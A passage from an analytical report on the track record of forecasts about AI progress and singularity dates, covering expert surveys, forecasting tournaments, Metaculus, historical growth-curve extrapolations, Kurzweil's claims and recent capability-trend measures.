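Even the easier version of the milestone came later than forecast. In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. Dating the milestone to 2023 is generous, because he left out the non-verbal parts and the model may have seen similar questions in training. Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists when they would be 90% sure that an event would have happened. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date, which would put the 90% date for this item at about 2011, still before 2023.

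The panel did better on some of its other items. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of median date, so where the table gives a range of dates, the range comes from the item's place in that list.

| Item | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shops linked directly to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–1979 | Began about on time, with electronic card authorisation in the 1970s |
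| Automated searches of legal information | 1974–1979 | Met by 1973, when the Lexis service opened |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 40 years late |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Did not happen |
| Widespread use of robots for household work and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Still unmet, apart from simple machines such as robot vacuum cleaners |
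| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest |
| People extend their intelligence through a direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | Unmet |

The panel was most accurate about storing, finding and sending records, which computers could already do on a small scale. Its dates for language and household robots were far too early. Its prediction about office work was also wrong, because much of the technology arrived but people moved into other jobs.

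Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, counts language translators among the predictions that came true. That is fair if timing is ignored, but they arrived forty years later than predicted. Bauman also notes a large error in the opposite direction, so the panels did not always expect change too soon. The 1964 study expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020.

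The Delphi rounds brought answers closer together. On repeated questions, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about 63% of its original size, although the automation panel's shrank only to 73%. Persuasion can't explain all of this, since some questions changed between rounds and people joined or left the panels. Agreement also doesn't show that a forecast is right. The final quartiles for the IQ item were only 16 years apart, but the earliest plausible date for the event is 23 years after the later quartile.

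### Other early surveys

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, and published the results the next year in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Almost none expected a computer with adult human intelligence within ten years. Most answers were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The 20-year forecast had failed by 1992, and the 50-year forecast had failed by 2022, unless one counts that year's language models as having adult human intelligence, which few people would. Michie's respondents were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky had been, which suggests that the famous predictions of the 1960s did not represent the whole field.

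By then the Delphi method had critics, including some at RAND. In 1974 RAND published an assessment by the psychologist Harold Sackman, who complained of vague questions and found that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

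Japan has the longest national record. Its government has run a large Delphi survey of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, usually looking about thirty years ahead. In later checks, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy counted around two-thirds of the topics in the early surveys as fully or partly realised. Fewer than a third of the topics in the 1971 survey had been fully realised after about twenty years. These figures cover many fields, including medicine and transport, so they are weak evidence about AI. They also measure whether a topic had been realised by the time of the check, which is easier to predict than the year.

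### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013, before most of the recent advances in AI. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this an even chance by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 170 people responded, and the researchers found some of them through conferences on general AI, where people tend to be more optimistic.

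AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has used larger samples and kept its questions nearly the same between surveys. It recruits researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. It asked a separate group when every *occupation* will be fully automatable.

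| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which gives the change since 2022 as 13 years. The table shows 12 because of a small difference in calculation. The edition published in September 2026 reportedly moved the date for all tasks earlier again, to 2042.

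The two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Yet in 2023 the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. This may be because people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which brought to mind obstacles that people don't think of when they imagine "every task". Nobody knows which question gets closer to what the researchers believe.

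The wording of the question also affects the dates people give. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The first version tends to produce earlier dates. AI Impacts combines both sets of answers, so its published year is partly a compromise between them.

A change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative than either date alone. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused nearly all of the 2022 questions, so new wording can't explain the earlier dates. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, although AI Impacts also recruited from more conferences in 2023. The forecast date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Such a large change after one year of news suggests that the earlier answers did not rest on firm knowledge.

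The choice of respondents can affect a forecast as much as the news does. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers who forecast AI results for 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the combined forecast of the 2023 survey, under essentially the same definition as AI Impacts uses. Like the general-AI researchers in Armstrong's data, these volunteers may have known more than others or have been more optimistic from the start.

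### Milestones that came early or late

Human-level AI has not arrived under AI Impacts' definition, so its main dates can't be scored yet. The surveys also include narrower milestones. Some of the dates from 2016 can already be compared with events:

| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that would receive high marks | 2026 | About three years early |
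| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | About 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Late |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due; limited driverless services began in 2025 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, on which the best human score was 90. The problems were already public, so the result is less convincing than one from a live exam, but the forecast date of 2050 leaves a lot of room for error. Robots could fold laundry by 2024, but more slowly than a person.

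Researchers in 2016 underestimated progress in writing and mathematics and overestimated progress in handling cloth. Language models improved by learning from huge amounts of existing text, but no comparable collection of data existed for physical work. A forecaster who expected all these skills to advance at about the same pace would have been too pessimistic about the first two and too optimistic about the third.

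*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists newer milestones given at least an even chance of being achieved by 2028. They include building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song that people can't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician. The two programming tasks look well within reach of current coding agents. The song is harder to score because the result would depend on the musician and the listeners.

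### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Participants gave probabilities for many events, debated them in teams and could then change their answers. The institute hoped to learn why the two groups disagreed about catastrophic risks, but most of the disagreement remained after the debate.

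Some of the shorter-term questions have since been resolved. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to results AI systems actually achieved:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
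| Result reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, so general forecasting experience did not make up for knowing less about AI on these questions.

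One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvements in language models helped with all four, so the results are closer to one large mistake about language models than to four separate ones.

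The institute found that participants overestimated progress in some climate technologies, so the bias was not the same everywhere. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The AI results are therefore not a good reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters on questions about 2100.

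### The 2026 expert panel and Metaculus

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI at regular intervals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from superforecasters. Both dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

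Both medians assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and panellists gave that a median chance of 80%. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is only about 40%, though this is a rough figure because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The definition is also demanding, because the AI has to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A system that outperformed most lawyers and programmers would still fail if it fell short of that level in teaching or management.

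A forecast of a panel's future opinion is easy to misread as the probability of an event. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after criticism from the pseudonymous blogger titotal. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world in 2030, and their average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance.

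Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, updates its estimates continuously. Its main question on general AI requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In 2020 the median date was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it had moved to 2031, according to a review by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In July 2026 the median was October 2032.

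The forecast date moved earlier by decades and then later by a year or so. About a year and a half passed during the second shift, so the remaining time hardly changed. Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of August 2028 in July 2026. It does not include the model car task, so part of the four-year gap between the two questions probably reflects doubts about robotics.

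People who forecast on Metaculus choose to take part, as Epoch AI's volunteers did, and they see the current estimate before they answer. Seeing the estimate helps them learn from one another, but it also means that their forecasts are not independent. Gordon and Helmer used anonymous feedback for the same purpose and accepted the same drawback.

### Whether researchers expect an intelligence explosion

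Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents both when AI would reach the human level and how soon afterwards it would greatly surpass people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this second step would take no more than two years, and a 75% chance that it would take no more than thirty. This implies that most respondents considered a very fast takeoff unlikely, but expected superintelligence to follow within a working lifetime.

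AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the argument more directly. The argument describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2022 the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that it was broadly correct. Respondents may have been judging different parts of the argument, since someone could accept the feedback loop but doubt the tenfold increase or the five years. The result shows that many AI researchers take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that returns to research are high enough to cause this acceleration.

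For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with programming, then takes over parts of research and finally does whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen after that.

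In 16 of the interviews, researchers doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Interviewees cited a shortage of computing power in 11 interviews and of data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. A PhD student argued that the best ideas are rare and hard even for experts to recognise, while a language model tends to learn what is typical. Others thought AI could generate plenty of ideas and the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad.

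Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen many confident objections fail and that their managers encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics said that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a reputation in academia. Either group could be biased. Company researchers see new systems first, but their employers profit from high expectations. Academics have less to gain from optimism but may know less about the latest systems.

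The sample is too small and selective to show what AI researchers believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the topic. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations from other participants. The team used an AI model to sort some answers into categories. Only one person developed the themes, so nobody checked whether another reader would have found the same ones. The participants' arguments are more useful than the percentages. Many also said what would change their minds, such as AI systems that complete week-long projects or make researchers ten times as productive, and AI companies can measure both.

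### Why low benchmark forecasts don't settle the wider effects

The participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts just before spending on language models rose sharply. They also could not have known how well developers would train models to reason through long problems, which greatly improved results in mathematics. A benchmark gives developers a clear target and automatic marking, so progress can be very fast once they concentrate on it. Forecasters who relied on the average pace of earlier years would miss this acceleration.

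Forecasters may have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating it. This is a good reason to forecast earlier dates for abilities similar to those the benchmarks test. It is a weaker reason to change forecasts of general AI, and weaker still for forecasts of AI's effects on employment or economic growth, which economists make separately.

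Correcting the experts' date of 2050 for general AI is difficult because past forecasts have erred in both directions. In 2022 the experts expected an Olympiad gold medal in eight years, and it took three. If general AI also arrived in three-eighths of the expected time, the date would be 2035. But researchers in 2016 expected that within about six years robots would fold laundry well, and eight years later they were still too slow. A proportional delay would move the date to at least 2058. The right correction depends on whether the remaining obstacles are more like mathematics or folding laundry, which can't be determined from past scores.

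Once an AI can do a task, a company still has to find a use for it, trust it, change how people work and sometimes wait for new laws or equipment before it affects society. AI Impacts deliberately excludes these steps when it asks about feasibility rather than adoption. The RAND panel was about right on electronic payments and legal searches, but its employment forecast was too early, since automation had not displaced a quarter of the workforce by the end of the 1970s. If the panel had learned in 1973 that legal databases were ahead of schedule and moved its employment forecast even earlier, the forecast would have been less accurate.

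## Long-run growth curves and the dates they predicted

Surveys and panels rely on judgement, but some researchers have tried to date a singularity by fitting a curve to centuries of growth and finding the year in which it becomes vertical. The best-known date comes from a 1960 equation in which world population became infinite on 13 November 2026. The equation stayed close to the real figures for more than thirty years, then missed them badly. Similar curves for economic output predict explosive growth around the middle of this century, but they share much of their data, and the ancient figures are largely guesswork. AI progress sped up around 2024, but a single change of pace fits the measurements at least as well as a curve that goes to infinity.

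### How a curve gives a date

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The simplest case is N = C ÷ (T − t), where N is the population in year t, C is a constant and T is the singular year, when the curve reaches infinity. Each time the number of years left until T halves, the population doubles.

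If N is world population in billions, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year T. The world had 2 billion people in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960, so 1/N fell from 1/2 to 1/3, a drop of 1/6, in 33 years. At the same pace, the remaining 1/3 would take another 66 years, which puts T at 2026. Nothing in the data marks that year as special, and the date depends entirely on the line staying straight.

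### The population equation of 1960

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, reached the same year by a more careful route. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his students argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming hazards and grow faster. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards:

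population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

Von Foerster's predicted date, 13 November 2026, had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The day was a joke, since 13 November was his birthday, as Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960). He and his students wanted societies to cut the birth rate by about half.

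They had some reason for confidence, because the equation fitted two thousand years of population data very well. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used it and the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the equation could not be relied on outside those two thousand years. When they ran it backwards, it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

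| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For the first three decades, the equation's population projections were slightly too low. Critics had called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, but according to the historian Alan MacEachern, its projections for the 1970s and 1980s were better than those of most demographers. A list of replies kept by Stuart Umpleby includes "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population fell behind the curve in about 1993. On November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and researchers marked the day with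 a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, described in Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

The growth pattern had broken down well before 1993. Under the equation, population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the peak of the actual growth rate at 2.1% in 1970, while other estimates put the peak in the early 1960s. Fast growth in the 1960s had put the actual population about 13% above the curve by 1975, and the curve took almost two more decades to catch up. Throughout that time, the forecast would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the population totals.

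The straight-line method shows the failure earlier. Each row below uses only the time that population took to rise by one billion:

| Rise in population | Years | Singular year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 1804–1927 | 2050 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 1927–1960 | 2026 |
| 3 to 4 billion | 1960–1974 | 2016 |
| 4 to 5 billion | 1974–1987 | 2039 |
| 5 to 6 billion | 1987–1999 | 2059 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 1999–2011 | 2083 |
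| 7 to 8 billion | 2011–2022 | 2099 |

Between 1974 and 2022, a span of 48 years, the singular year in the last column moved later by 83 years. If growth had stayed hyperbolic, the year would have settled on a single date.

In Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears attributes the failure of the 1960 forecast to a mistake about what caused population growth. He explains that the boom came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children, and not from rising births. Death rates could not keep falling at the same pace forever. The birth rate has since dropped to slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut von Foerster and his students had called for.

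Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the curve with data up to 2023 and found that population growth had followed a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2030, but only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which would have become infinite in 3130. The change in growth moved the predicted date 1,100 years earlier, and Yakovenko attributes that change to industry and fossil fuels.

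He replaces the singularity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This forecast already looks doubtful, because the world had 8.06 billion people in 2023 and was adding around 70 million a year, enough to pass his peak by 2026. The steep fall comes from his choice of a symmetrical formula, which rounds off the old curve but does not model births and deaths.

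### From population to economic output

Later researchers turned to economic output, which matters more for a technological singularity. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer had set out the usual explanation for accelerating growth. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and growth speeds up as the loop repeats. Ord's equation for self-improving software has the same structure, with AI systems in place of people.

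*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world output between the years 1 and 1973 as growing in proportion to 1 ÷ (T − t)², where t is the current year and T is the year in which the formula becomes infinite. Output therefore quadruples each time the number of years left until T halves. The period ends in 1973 because population began to depart from hyperbolic growth in the 1960s.

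In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) modelled two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. The model gives no date for a singularity. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode of growth might appear within a century, with output doubling in days. If the present economy grows 3% a year, it doubles every 23 years, and one growing a hundred times faster would double about every 12 weeks.

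Hanson's caution is necessary because three periods contain only two transitions, which provide very little evidence about when a third will come or how large it will be. He also found that the two differed, with the change from farming to industry smoother than the change from hunting to farming. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the record could reflect either separate modes or continuous acceleration. The difference matters because if the modes are separate, as in Hanson's reading, growth could stay at its present pace for a long time and then jump without much warning.

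Johansen and Sornette extended von Foerster's method to world output since the year 0, the Dow Jones share index since 1790 and several other stock indices. They allowed growth to oscillate around the main curve, with oscillations that shortened as the predicted date approached. The population and Dow data gave similar dates, and tests with slightly different population data gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

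That margin understates the uncertainty. Simpler fits gave 2078 for population and about 2067 for the two main US share indices. Johansen and Sornette tested the population date by removing data points, and seven of the eight versions agreed. The eighth, whose data ended in 1970, gave a significantly different date.

They interpret a singularity in the equations as a sign of an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, not as a prediction that anything will become infinite. They think the slowdown in population growth since 1970 may be the start of this change. The curves of physical systems do often round off near such points. But this reading makes the theory hard to refute, because both acceleration and slowdown count as evidence for it.

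Their forecast for the Dow is easier to check. They expected it to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking the extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt". The index ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first part of the forecast was a few years early. It ended 2025 at about 48,000, about half the level they predicted for 2026.

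The most sophisticated attempt is *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) by David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy. An ordinary curve fit treats a plague or a war as a temporary deviation from a fixed path. In Roodman's model, random shocks change the level from which the economy continues to grow, so they can delay or hasten everything that follows. The model therefore produces a spread of possible futures instead of a single curve. Roodman fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE, with some versions starting earlier. Output almost always explodes in the simulated futures, and the median year for the explosion is 2047.

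Roodman called this result implausible and noted that the model did not account well for the steady growth of recent decades. When he added natural resources that an economy can use up, the infinities disappeared, but an explosion could then lead to a collapse. He took the results as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has looked for the past century. His May 2026 version, Roodman (2026), keeps the median of 2047 and adds that accelerating growth is easier to explain in theory than constant growth.

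### Ancient data and the modern slowdown

The dates of 2047 and 2052 are close together, but they do not independently confirm each other. Johansen and Sornette got their output figures from Hanson, who had used a series compiled by the economist Brad De Long, and Roodman drew on the same line of research.

Nobody kept accounts of the world economy in 5000 BCE, so its output has to be estimated. According to Hanson, De Long joined standard figures for recent output to population estimates for much earlier periods. For most of history, his output series is therefore essentially population multiplied by a guess about income per person. Even the population figures are partly artificial. Johansen and Sornette acknowledge that those for past centuries all come from some sort of statistical regression. If historians filled gaps in the record with smooth curves, it is not surprising that a smooth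 growth curve fits the result.

Whatever the errors in the ancient figures, growth has clearly been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. It is much less clear that growth accelerated steadily for ten thousand years. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* defines this "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" as the claim that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Testing it requires fairly accurate growth rates for periods in which even population size is uncertain.

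The second objection is that growth has not accelerated in the period with the best data. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* finds no sign of it speeding up. On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate rises fastest near the end, so the acceleration should be easiest to see in recent data. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman replies that there have been other slowdowns, and that each ended in a burst of innovation. That is a reason not to treat the present pace as permanent, but it doesn't indicate when the next burst will come.

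The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that such a burst might require restoring an old loop in which extra output led to extra people, some of whom had new ideas. The loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI might restore it by letting companies turn money directly into researchers. If so, an explosion depends on what AI can do and on the returns to research, and a curve fitted to the Roman Empire and the Middle Ages contains almost no information about either.

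### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's version relies mainly on computing. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he assumes that the speed of computers rises with knowledge of how to build them, and that faster computers help people gain that knowledge more quickly. This makes computing power grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises too, producing a double exponential. He expects a new technology to take over when one reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

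Even a double exponential is finite at every date, so the law alone cannot produce a singular year. It does imply that doubling times keep shrinking, which can be checked. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing power per dollar had once doubled every three years and was now doubling every year. His later figures show an 11,200-fold increase from 2005 to 2023, or one doubling every 16 months, so growth remained exponential but did not keep getting faster.

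Other figures suggest slower progress. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing has historically fallen by around 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought only about 600 times as much computing after 18 years. The comparison is rough, because Kurzweil follows the best machines of each period while Todd describes prices more generally. Todd also reports that prices rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. He suggests that demand for AI may have caused the rise, in which case the rise is weak evidence about whether chips are still improving.

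In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that $4,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2019, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second. After inflation, that money would have bought five of Nvidia's best consumer graphics cards in 2019, with a combined speed of about 70 trillion calculations a second, almost 300 times too slow. The cards were about eight times faster at the less precise arithmetic common in AI, but still far too slow. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 10 trillion calculations a second, the same cards were seven times faster than necessary. The year in which a computer "matches" a brain means little because estimates of the brain's speed differ so much.

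Kurzweil also applies the law to the history of life and civilisation. He plots milestones such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer against the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present.

Critics object that such a chart shows acceleration by construction, because people remember more of the recent past and divide it more finely. Suppose a historian lists the most important events of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each is a tenth as long as the one before. The pattern converges on the historian's own time, whether that is 1500 or 2005. Johansen and Sornette report that the physicist Sergei Kapitza used an encyclopedia to argue that historical epochs shrink this way, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale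 of time before the present.

Kurzweil responded by combining 15 lists compiled by other people and organisations. This deals with the suspicion that he picked events to suit his curve, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share because they were looking back from roughly the same date.

Quantities such as world population are better evidence of acceleration than a chart of milestones, because they don't depend on anyone's choice of events. World population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, but only 123 years to double from 1 billion to 2 billion, so the acceleration was real up to the middle of the twentieth century. The same figures also show it ending, which a chart of milestones could easily miss.

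### What the AI measures show

Numerical records of AI progress now exist, though they cover only a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 benchmarks. Because models took different tests, Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, using a method similar to those exam boards use. In the simplest version, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

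Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The points have no natural meaning, so a model with 150 points is not 15% more capable than one with 130. When points rise steadily, the odds of success grow by a steady multiple, so the same progress looks linear in points and exponential in odds.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI systems attempt them. It fits a curve relating each system's success rate to task length and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% (about 12 after a correction by METR) but only one hour at 80%. The horizon also doesn't mean that a system can work unsupervised for that long in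 an ordinary job, where tasks are less clearly defined.

Progress on both measures sped up around 2024. The best score on Epoch's index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singular date, fit four measures of AI progress. The measures are the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

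A curve with more adjustable parameters can always fit past data more closely, so a good fit to the past proves little. Epoch used cross-validation, which tests each curve on data it has not been fitted to. For the capabilities index, Epoch first fitted every curve to results up to June 2024 and measured each one's error on the results of the next six months. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again and repeated the test until it ran out of data. Epoch judged the curve with the smallest average error to be the best.

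Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards continuously fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

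WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. The speed-up may therefore be much weaker in work that is harder to check. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

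The label "reasoning models" covers several changes that came within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and let models compute more before answering. The curves can't separate the effects of these changes.

A steeper line does not imply a singularity either, because a singularity would require progress to keep speeding up. If METR's horizon doubled in 89 days and each later doubling took 80% as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 445 days. If every doubling took 89 days, the horizon would be about 17 times as long after a year and would never become infinite. A single drop in doubling time from 196 days to 89 is compatible with either pattern. Later estimates of around four months give no sign of further shortening, though some of them use the 80%-success horizon.

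Six-month tests are also poor for distinguishing these possibilities, because a hyperbola looks much like a gentler curve until its singular date is near. Von Foerster's equation would probably have passed a series of short-range tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

Results since the study favour a steady pace. In Epoch's data up to September 2026, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same as its earlier estimate. METR's time horizon is less useful here because its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the best models have reached that limit.

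Single models can also give a false impression of acceleration. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's version. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance, Anthropic catching up after a slow period, or an unusually large training run. AI speeding up its own development is also possible, but capability scores can't confirm it without evidence from inside the companies, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic.

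## Economic data: automation and growth forecasts against the record

The singularity scenario makes claims about economic output and work, which capability tests don't measure. Economists have long records of both, and so far these show no explosive change. The automation warnings of the 1960s were wrong about jobs, although several made weaker claims than later writers remember. By mid-2026 AI had brought an enormous investment boom, some signs of weaker hiring of young workers, and at most a modest rise in productivity.

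### The automation debate of the 1960s

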